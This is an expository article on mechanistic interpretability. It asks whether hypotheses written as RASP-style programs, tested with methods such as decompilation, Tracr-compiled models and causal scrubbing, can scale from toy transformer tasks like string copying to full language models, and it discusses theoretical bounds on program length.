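# Can hypotheses written as programs scale from toy tasks to language models?

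## What a program-level hypothesis is and what scaling one would mean

A program-level hypothesis is a claim about what a neural network computes, written as code that gives a definite result for every input. Such hypotheses belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Most of them concern transformers, the network design behind current language models, and many use RASP, a small programming language from 2021 whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The approach has worked on toy tasks, where researchers train a small transformer on one synthetic problem with a known rule, such as sorting a list or copying a string. People disagree about whether it can work for language models, partly because they mean different things by "scaling".

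### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and in the standard design adds numbers for the token's position. Each position then has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

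Attention heads move information between positions. From the residual stream a head computes a query vector q for the position that receives information, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each position that might supply it. The product of a query and a key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the weight that position i gives to position j is

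```
weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j) / sum over s of exp(q_i · k_s)
```

The head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the values. In a language model the sum covers only positions up to i, since the model has to predict what comes next. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern.

Each layer also has an MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. If it is wide enough, it can approximate almost any function of the information already at that position. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into next-token logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring token is the model's top prediction.

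### RASP

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, have a familiar symbolic counterpart in finite-state machines. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposes a counterpart for transformers, a programming language called RASP. A RASP program starts from two sequences, the tokens and their indices (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

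Element-wise operations act on each position by itself, as an MLP does. On a three-token input, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3].

Select stands in for the attention pattern. It compares every key with every query under a yes-or-no rule and returns a grid of true and false. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the rule "key is less than query", the row for query 1 selects the first position, the row for query 2 the first two, and the row for query 3 all three. Aggregate then averages the selected values in each row, so the values [10, 20, 30] become [10, 15, 20]. When a row selects exactly one position, RASP returns that value unchanged, so a program can copy a token from one position to another. If a row selects nothing, the result is a default value.

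A select followed by an aggregate corresponds roughly to one attention head, and no other RASP operation combines information from different positions. RASP also has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its main simplification is to give every selected position the same weight, whereas a real head can weight positions unevenly. D-RASP, a 2026 dialect, uses softmax instead, and trained transformers can be translated into it. Researchers use C-RASP, a more restricted dialect, to predict which tasks a transformer can learn to do on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

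### Copying a string by hand

Suppose the task is to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. The model sees the string, then a separator SEP, and has to write the string out again one token at a time. If the sequence so far is "c a b SEP c", the right next token is "a". Two lines of RASP find it:

```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
next = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
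```

The first line stores at every position the token that came just before it.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | a | b | SEP | c |
| Stored previous token | none | c | a | b | SEP |

The second line compares each position's own token with all the stored tokens. The last position holds "c", and only position 1 has "c" stored. The token at position 1 is "a", so the program outputs "a". On the next step, the last token is "a" and position 2 has "a" stored, so the program outputs the token at position 2, which is "b".

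The code names no particular letter and no particular length, so the same two lines serve for three tokens or three hundred. They do need some help at the edges. No position has SEP in storage when the copying begins, so the program needs an extra rule to produce the first token, and it needs another to stop. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained a small transformer on this task and extracted a program from its weights. They got the same two steps, along with special handling for the separator and a constant that favours the end marker when nothing else has a high score. (RASP in its original form also lets a position draw on later ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a variant, RASP-L, that by default allows only the current and earlier positions, and includes its own program for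 copying unique tokens.)

This program is the induction head, which interpretability researchers had described before anyone decompiled it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads in different layers. One copies information from each token to the position after it, and the other uses that information to find what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. The paper defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one and raises that token's logit. The rule "A B … A, therefore B" applies to any tokens A and B.

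The copying program therefore matters more to the debate than its size suggests, because researchers have found its counterpart in real language models. It is less certain how much of a language model's behaviour it accounts for. Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models but largely correlational for large ones. Later ablations, in which researchers remove components to see what depends on them, added causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences when all their induction heads were zeroed. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

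That result shows that the predictions depend on those heads, but not whether the heads compute the exact match in the second line of code. Olsson and colleagues suspected that large models run a "fuzzy" version, which completes a pattern when the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones. If so, the `==` in the program would be the wrong operation, or at best an approximation.

### Programs, circuits and verbal descriptions

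Interpretability researchers more often report a circuit than a program. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) define a circuit as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation graph that executes a specific task. In practice, that means a list of heads and MLPs with the connections between them. The usual measure of a circuit's quality is faithfulness. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) illustrate it with subject-verb agreement in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measure how far the model's preference for a singular verb shifts between "The books on the table" and "The book on the table". Then they freeze every connection outside the circuit at its value for the first sentence and measure the shift again. Faithfulness is the circuit's shift divided by the full model's, so a perfect score is 1.

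A circuit identifies which components matter but not what operation each one performs, and researchers usually find it on one template. In copying, for example, the pair of tokens that determines the answer can sit anywhere in the string. Huang and colleagues point out that a standard circuit would therefore connect the prediction to every position through redundant edges, and a longer string would need another graph. A program represents all of those edges as one aggregate.

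Circuits can differ between sentence templates even when the length hardly changes. In a comparison of circuits for individual sentences in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no connections in common. Wu and colleagues, who made the comparison, conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every way of phrasing it. This is often used as an argument for programs, which give an answer for every input. But the model may still switch mechanisms from one phrasing to the next, and a single short program would then be right about some phrasings and wrong about others.

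Verbal descriptions have a different weakness. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, object that natural-language accounts of a component can be ambiguous, and that nobody can insert one into a model to test it. Suppose a head is described as copying "whatever followed the current token earlier in the text", and the input is "c a c b SEP c". Both "a" and "b" followed "c". RASP's aggregate would average the two. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, obtained Python programs from specially constrained transformers. Those programs break such ties by taking the closest match, which gives "b". The English description fits both behaviors, while correctly copying the text before SEP would give "a". Whoever writes the code has to choose a rule, and an experiment can show that choice to be wrong.

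### Testing a program against a model

The easiest way to test a program is to compare its outputs with the model's. Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counts in training. They accept a program if its match accuracy is at least 90%.

Matching a program's outputs is weak evidence that a model works the same way, because different algorithms can solve the same task. In the original RASP work, Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, worked out how many layers and heads each program needed, and trained transformers of that size. The best model passed 99.5% accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, but the attention patterns fully matched the written program on only one, counting how often each token occurs in a sequence that begins with a marker. For reversing a string, one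 head behaved as the program required and the other had learned something else. For sorting, a transformer with one layer fewer than the program needed did just as well, apparently by counting how often each symbol of its small alphabet appeared. When the researchers also rewarded the intended attention patterns during training on three of the harder tasks, the models learned them and still scored above 99%, so the transformers could run the human-written programs even though ordinary training often produced a different solution.

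A stricter test is to check whether the program's intermediate variables exist inside the model and play the role the program gives them. Researchers do this with an interchange intervention, copying an internal activation from one run into another. In the copying program, the variable to check is the previous token stored at each position. The model should predict "a" on "c a b SEP c" and "e" on "d c e SEP c". Researchers then overwrite the stored tokens at positions 1 and 2 of the first run with those from the second. Position 2 now stores "c" while its own token is still "b", so if the program describes the model correctly, the prediction changes to "b", which neither run gives by itself. A model that reached the right answers another way would not be expected to predict "b".

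Researchers can also replace part of a model with the program and run the rest of the model on the program's output. Hayes and colleagues do this with Python functions that compute an attention head's pattern from the text, and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. Researchers should compare this drop with the drop from deleting the head, because if a head contributes almost nothing, almost any replacement will barely change the predictions.

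All these tests are easier to trust if someone first tries them on a model whose program is known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides such models with a compiler that turns RASP code into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each one can take. It then converts element-wise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention blocks, assigns the blocks to layers, and gives each variable a separate part of the residual stream. Recovering the program from such a model is a minimum check for an interpretability method.

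Tracr also showed that a model's outputs can stay nearly correct while its internals change. Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled sorting model into a smaller residual stream, using a training objective that favored preserving the original layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. It seemed to encode one variable, the target position of each number, differently. The source code no longer described the compressed model exactly.

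Compiled models have since become a standard testbed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a set of 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86 programs with their compiled transformers. Other researchers have reversed the compilation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to recover RASP code from the weights Tracr produced, before Huang and colleagues worked on transformers that had learned their tasks through ordinary training. The newest approach is to construct networks by writing their weights directly, without RASP or a compiler, as in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026).

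### Four senses of scaling

One way to scale is to use longer inputs. A program for copying should work on strings of any length, so one can test whether the model does too. Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs longer than those seen in training. Huang and colleagues train on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and test on inputs of up to 150. The model can stay tiny as the inputs get longer.

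**Larger models.** GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Hayes and colleagues study has 672. Frontier models are larger still, by a wide margin. With more components, a mechanism could be in more places, and several mechanisms could combine in more ways to produce a behavior.

Scaling can mean moving from synthetic strings to natural text. On a toy task, the researcher knows the rule in advance and can tell a wrong program from a wrong model. Ordinary text has no such rule. Its regularities are also much looser than those in "c a b SEP c". The word "the" may be followed by dozens of different words on one page, so what followed it last time is a poor guide to what comes next. Some datasets fall in between. Hayes and colleagues, for example, derive their programs from TinyStories, a collection of stories they chose because the text is simple.

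Scaling could mean writing a program that accounts for everything a network does, instead of one behaviour, such as copying, or one head. Weiss and colleagues, who built RASP, did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it, and Lindner and colleagues, who built Tracr, thought it would likely never produce a full language model. Huang and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data contains so much grammar and world knowledge.

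Progress in one of these senses is little evidence of progress in the others. The decompiled copying program covers a complete network and much longer inputs, but the network is small and the strings are synthetic. The Python programs of Hayes and colleagues describe heads in much larger models, on something closer to ordinary text, but each program describes only where a single head attends. The model's own weights still determine what the head then passes along.

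People disagree about whether language models contain compact programs for individual tasks, meaning programs that are accurate but short enough for a person to read. Huang and colleagues think this is plausible and point to the induction head as a sign of it. The template results of Wu and colleagues are a reason for doubt, because a model that uses different circuits for different wordings of a task may have no single program for it.

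## Why state an interpretability hypothesis as a program

The main reason to write a hypothesis as a program is that a program gives definite predictions for text its author never looked at. If the model behaves differently from the program on that text, the hypothesis is wrong, and anyone can check this. An English description commits its author to much less, because readers can decide afterwards what it covered.

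### Three programs for one sentence

Take the sentence "this head does induction". Someone who has watched a head attend to whatever followed the current word last time could reasonably write it, and it fits at least three programs. As in the copying program, `prev` is the token one place back; `prev2` is the token two places back. In loose RASP, the head might attend to any of these:

```
A: select(prev, tokens, ==)                 (every match, with equal weight)
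B: select(prev, tokens, ==)                 (only the latest match)
C: select(prev, tokens, ==) and select(prev2, prev, ==)
```

A and B look for the current token earlier in the text, while C looks for the current token together with the one before it. If each word is one token, all three attend to "Reed" on "old Tom Reed met Ann and old Tom". A second example is "old Tom Reed met young Tom Hall and old Tom".

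| Program | Where the head attends | Word it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Reed" and "Hall", half each | a tie |
| B | "Hall" | Hall |
| C | "Reed" | Reed |

The usual test for induction heads, a string of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, would barely distinguish the three programs. If no token occurs twice within the string, they pick the same position throughout the second copy, except at its first token, where C finds no match. The sentence about Tom does distinguish them, and researchers don't have to find such sentences by hand. Because the hypotheses are programs, a researcher can run A and C over a large collection of text and keep every place where they disagree, which is impossible with two people's readings of an English phrase.

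Rival programs can agree on every input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes six hand-written RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and compare it with the expected order. The other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers from that range with no duplicates must be a permutation. The two methods give the same outputs, so the researchers built 100 networks for each program and compared the networks' internal representations. On a scale where 1 means two programs are indistinguishable by this comparison, pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting program and a duplicate-checking program averaged 0.01.

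### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a general way to test a hypothesis inside the model. According to the paper, every hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, so a researcher should swap them and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C does nothing relevant. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the researcher can run the model on the first input with A's activation from the second, and the answer should not change. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the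 hypothesis allows in a single run, randomly choosing the inputs that supply the replacement activations. The researcher then measures the model's loss, its average prediction error. Redwood Research preferred activations from real inputs because zeros and averages can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use.

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applies this to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The model's loss was 0.160 on web text, measured at positions where the current token was one that induction tends to help with. The loss rose to 0.213 when the model's two induction heads received an unrelated text instead. A hypothesis about the heads could then be scored by the share of that 0.053 gap it closed.

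They began with the standard account, which is also the second line of the copying program. In this account, the head's keys come from the previous-token head, and its queries and values come straight from the tokens. Together, these claims restored 35% of the gap. Tested one at a time, the claim about values restored 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries only 51%. This is evidence against the two-line program as an account of this model, even though the experiment tested only where the head gets its information and not whether it compares tokens with `==`.

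The researchers then revised the hypothesis step by step.

| What the hypothesis allows the induction heads to use | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|
| Current token for queries and values, previous token for keys | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads at those positions | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for keys and queries | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
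| As in the 76% version, but treating those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| Also a special case for quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops | 89% |

The increase from 62% to 76% is consistent with program C, since the researchers suspected that the heads respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match. They did not establish the exact rule.

Some of the people who wrote the original induction-head paper guessed roughly the right range for the low first score when Redwood's researchers described the experiment to them. So these experts already knew that the standard account was a simplification, but outsiders could not tell from the phrase "induction head" how much that account left out.

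### Testing explanations in words

Researchers have also tested explanations written in plain English, on a much larger scale. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons (the units of an MLP) in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then read each explanation and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in a few texts. The explanation's score was the correlation between those predictions and the real activations.

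Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 explanations with GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8. They read each one as a claim that the neuron responds to all the strings the explanation describes and to no others. On average, the neuron responded to 64% of the strings its explanation described, and the explanation described only half of the strings the neuron responded to. Within this group, explanations with higher scores were no more accurate, but all the scores were near the top of the scale, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

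Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but someone explains it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from the five texts that excited the neuron most and five random ones. The random texts will almost never contain "2001", so the false half of the explanation will rarely lower the score.

The same researchers also intervened on neurons. On the prompt "The year after 2023 is", they would replace a supposed year neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran these tests on groups of neurons for several concepts. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Numbers were an exception, but even there a simple search for neurons whose activity tracked the right tokens did far better. The poor results partly reflect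 the choice of neurons, since a concept can spread over hundreds of them, and better-worded explanations would not fix that.

OpenAI's explanations were also often vague. More than 30% contain "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. Huang, Geiger and colleagues needed GPT-3.5 to decide which strings an explanation covered, and they discarded ambiguous cases. For explanations about spelling, they wrote small pattern-matching programs instead. They suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations in general.

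Since then, most of this work has moved from neurons to features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds when it learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) credits Delphi, an open-source system from the research group EleutherAI, with cutting the cost of scoring about 150-fold. In one newer test, called fuzzing, a language model reads an explanation and a snippet with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

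These scores have problems that better models do not remove. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pictures of dogs and cats. The explanation "animal" gets a perfect score if the only test is whether the pictures that excite the unit show animals, and "dog" gets one if the only test is whether pictures of dogs excite it. When the researchers randomly removed correct labels or added false ones, only five of 18 scoring methods reliably detected the change. The method behind OpenAI's scores, which mixes top and random examples, was among those that failed.

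In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the autoencoders' features scored similarly for both, especially for the larger models. The features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so an explanation such as "the word Tuesday" could be accurate without describing anything produced by training.

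It is also unclear what a score measures. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalyzed 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on GPT-2 small. The software had cut most snippets so that the feature's strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations and 0.5 for guessing. The stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. Under a more cautious assumption, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer clearly outscored the language models. A rule that only counted the marks still scored 0.969.

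Verbal explanations still have some value. On ordinary text with the cue removed, one commercial scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when using the real explanations and 0.013 when using shuffled ones. But *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices such as the text collection, the explaining model and the phrasing account for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder does. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky.

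Writing an explanation as code would remove the need for a judge to interpret it. Partly structured descriptions still need a judge. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes a formal language for features, but its evaluation relies on GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a description matches a text. Code would not fix the other problems. A program can be perfectly accurate for a head in a random network, and badly chosen test inputs will inflate a program's score as easily as a sentence's. Chen advises reporting the best score that a rule can get without reading the explanation. The counterpart for programs is to report how well a trivial program does.

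### Objections

A strict enough test would reject any program that a person could read, because no exact program is true of a trained network. Softmax gives every position some weight, so a head never computes a pure `==`. Whether a hypothesis passes therefore depends on how much error the researcher tolerates. Redwood Research admitted that it was inconsistent about this. Its swaps require exact equality under the hypothesis, but its researchers accepted hypotheses that lost some performance. One of them wrote some months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In the group's study of a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, a hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance but left a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored its input and always guessed the base rate would have had a lower loss, 0.573. The percentage was high because 0% was set at the very large loss of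 a confident model with shuffled answers.

A tolerance is still workable if the researcher fixes it beforehand, compares the result with sensible baselines, and makes it smaller than the difference between the rival programs. If A and C agree on 95 of 100 inputs, a threshold of 90% agreement, like the one in the decompilation work on small transformers, could pass both, whichever one the model runs. Testing the five inputs where they differ would show which one it is. For circuits, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes the standard explicit with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts, and applies them to six published circuits.

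Another worry is that a researcher whose program fails can keep adding exceptions and testing again until it passes. The table above shows this happening, including a special case for "a" and "an" that its inventors called "clearly somewhat wrong". But readers can see the patches and what they leave unexplained. The version that scored 91% did so by letting several heads run untouched, which explains less about them, and the researchers went back to a more specific version that scored 86%. When a hypothesis relies on a phrase like "related to", readers can adjust its meaning in their heads to fit the results, and nobody records the change.

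A hypothesis written as a readable program can still overfit. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on scoring an explanation with different inputs from those that produced it, which matters even more if a language model writes hundreds of candidate programs and keeps the best. A false hypothesis can also pass the swap test. If two features nearly always occur together in the data, for instance, the swaps cannot reveal that the researcher has named the wrong one. To guard against false hypotheses, Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the hypothesis left out something important.

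A long enough program can pass every test, since a table of all inputs and outputs is a program, and so are the weights together with the code that runs them. Even moderate accuracy can take a lot of code. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, found that around 100 rules per feature could describe most of the attention features they studied in GPT-2 small, with later layers needing more. A patient person could read 100 rules for one feature, but nobody will do so for every feature of all 144 heads. A long program still has some advantages, since a computer can run it on new text and search for its mistakes, and Redwood Research hoped for uses in which no human reads the explanation at all. But for someone who wants to understand the model, the program has to be limited in length as well as accurate.

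Finally, people may study what is easy to test instead of what matters. Sorting, copying and balanced parentheses are common in this literature because everyone knows the right answer. Even the induction result comes from a favourable selection of tokens, and the researchers note that their hypotheses recovered less when scored on all tokens. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and that the attempt was not worth making. He would judge work on model internals by whether it helps with some practical task.

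His standard is compatible with the case for programs. One test the group proposed is whether an explanation helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail, and a precise program is well suited to this. If a head runs program C, a text that repeats two words but needs a different continuation the second time should push the model towards the wrong word. A researcher can write that text before looking at the model.

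## What theory says about the length of the program

A fixed procedure can convert the weights of any transformer in a broad class into an exactly equivalent program in a RASP-like language. For a network shaped like GPT-2 small, that program would have more lines than all the world's computers could store, so it is of little use to a reader. The important question is whether a much shorter program could give the same outputs, or nearly the same, and known results only partly settle it.

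### Translating a transformer exactly

D-RASP, the softmax dialect that Huang and colleagues designed for their decompilation work, replaces RASP's yes-or-no matching with numerical scores. Every variable holds a vector at each position. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, whose vectors are all zeros except for a single 1 that marks which token or which position it is. Four operations build everything else:

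```
select:        score(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ · A · v_k(s)
aggregate:     v(i) = sum over s ≤ i of softmax(scores)(i, s) · w(s)
element-wise:  v(i) = f(v1(i), v2(i), ...)
project:       logits(i) = A · v(i)
```

Position i receives information and position s might supply it. The matrix A is part of the program. If both variables are `token`, the entry in row x and column y is the score for query token x and key token y. A matrix with 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere behaves almost like `==`, since softmax then gives a matching token about 22,000 times the weight of a non-matching one.

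Huang and colleagues prove that a GPT-2-style transformer translates exactly into D-RASP if its layer normalization is linear. In the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part. A head computes both its query and its key from that sum, so their product expands into four terms, as (a + b)(c + d) does. Each term becomes one select, and adding the four scores before the softmax gives the head's original attention weights. The head's output splits into an average over tokens and an average over positions, each computed by one aggregate. The MLP becomes an element-wise operation whose function is the MLP itself. The proof repeats these steps for the next layer, where the residual stream has more parts.

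The number of lines does not depend on the network's width, because D-RASP absorbs the width into its matrices. Earlier translations into formal logic usually needed a formula for every dimension of the residual stream. A restricted form of D-RASP, with rounding and without `pos`, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. Even individual lines of an exact translation may be unreadable, because the output of an MLP stays in the network's own coordinates and a variable that comes from it may mean nothing to a person. The theorem covers only GPT-2's way of encoding positions, and newer language models typically use others.

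### Linear layer normalization

Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the numbers at that position, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result. The division blocks the proof because the standard deviation depends on all the parts of the stream together, so the normalized sum of a token part and a position part is not the sum of two normalized parts. The theorem assumes that a constant can replace the standard deviation.

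GPT-2 does not meet this condition as released, but a lightly retrained copy can. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalizations in all four sizes of GPT-2 with linear versions. Replacing them all at once broke the models, so they replaced one at a time and trained a little after each step on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also retrained a control copy of each model with its normalization intact. The table gives the linear version's extra prediction loss compared with the better of the original and the control. The Pile is a broader text collection, and its filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

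| Model | Training steps | Extra loss, OpenWebText | Extra loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

An extra loss of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct next token roughly 10% less probability, on a geometric average. This increase is modest and does not grow with the size of the model. On the unfiltered Pile, however, the linear version of GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median losses were nearly the same (1.09 and 1.01). The difference in averages comes from a handful of sequences on which the linear model was extremely overconfident.

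The linear copies also differ internally from the original models. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last layer help regulate how confident the predictions are by acting through layer normalization. Ablating them raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the linear copy. A program translated from the copy would therefore be exact for the copy but wrong about this mechanism in GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the copies as proxies, and they left newer families of models to future work.

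### Counting the lines

The length of the translated program can be calculated from its construction. Suppose n variables exist before a layer with H heads. Each head needs a select for every pair of variables, one as query and one as key, which makes H·n² selects. Each head also averages every variable, which adds H·n aggregates and brings the number of variables to (H+1)·n. Huang and colleagues then give each of these its own element-wise line, which adds (H+1)·n lines and as many new variables, so the next layer starts with 2(H+1)·n variables.

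With four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer and the number of selects a hundredfold.

| Layer | Variables before it | Selects | Aggregates | Element-wise lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

At the end of the program, one line per variable projects that variable to the output, and two more lines add a constant and compute the prediction. A one-layer model therefore has 34 + 20 + 2 = 56 lines, and a four-layer model has 16,181,614 + 20,000 + 2 = 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues report the same totals.

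They give no figure for GPT-2 small, but the same arithmetic applies to its 12 layers of 12 heads. The number of variables grows 26-fold per layer and reaches about 7 × 10^15 before the last layer. Squaring that and multiplying by 12 gives roughly 6.5 × 10^32 lines. Printing the program at a billion lines a second would take about 2 × 10^16 years, more than a million times the age of the universe.

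These totals overstate the length of the theorem's program, which represents each whole MLP with a single line. Splitting an MLP into separate functions of each variable is a later simplification and is generally only approximate. Without this split, the line-counting code that Huang and colleagues publish gives 38 lines for the one-layer model, 331,700 for the four-layer model, and about 1.7 × 10^26 for a model with the shape of GPT-2 small. The length still grows exponentially with the number of layers.

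The line count is an upper limit that comes from one way of writing the program, and a much shorter equivalent may exist. The one-layer and four-layer models in this example both learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and pruning reduced their programs to equivalent three-line versions. The lines are also very repetitive. All the matrices in the GPT-2 small program come from the same 124 million weights, recombined along every possible path through the network, so the network itself is a far shorter description of what it computes.

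A program with few lines can still contain a lot of information. In a toy task with 20 tokens, a select that compares tokens with tokens has a matrix of 400 entries, which a reader can view as a heat map. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the same line would need a matrix of about 2.5 billion entries, some 20 times the number of weights in GPT-2 small. If the matrix follows a simple rule, such as "10 if the tokens match, otherwise 0", the program only has to state the rule. If it follows no rule, the program has to include every entry. A fair measure of length therefore has to count all the information in a program, including the contents of its matrices and functions.

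### What stored knowledge requires

Some programs cannot be short when their length is measured in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and most strings have no program much shorter than themselves because there are too few short programs. There are 2^N strings of N bits but fewer than 2^(N−10) programs shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

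Suppose a language model has memorized a random string of a million bits and outputs it after a short prompt. Any program that reproduces the model's outputs must also output the string after that prompt. The program and the prompt together therefore describe the string, so they must contain about a million bits. This holds for any programming language, because changing the language adds at most a constant. Dates of birth, phone numbers and the names of minor characters in novels are not perfectly random, but no rule generates them, so a program that reproduces a model's knowledge of them has to contain them in some form.

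In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can hold. They trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of random tokens, where there is nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. A token drawn at random from V possibilities carries log2(V) bits, so they knew exactly how much information each dataset contained. They used the trained model's probabilities to compute how many bits someone with the model would still need to write the data down, and counted the bits saved as memorized information. As the dataset grew, the saving rose and levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights at twice the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

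At that rate, GPT-2 small could hold about 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes. A long novel in plain text is about one megabyte. This figure extrapolates from the models in the capacity table, which had at most 6.9 million parameters, and the rate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed a similar procedure with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own transformers, which would give GPT-2 small 12 megabytes. The paper treats its measurements as the amounts the models did store, not the most they could store.

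Both estimates describe a model filled with random data, which differs from real training text. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorize individual examples until they reach capacity, then replace some of that detail with reusable patterns. In their example, a model that gives the correct value of 2^100 may have calculated it without having seen it. A program that can multiply does not need to store the answer.

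Their measure of memorization on text doesn't settle how much a program would have to store, because they count something as general knowledge if a larger model trained on much more text could also predict it. The capital of France would probably qualify, since it appears all over the internet. But "Paris" can't be deduced from "France", so a program would still need an entry for it.

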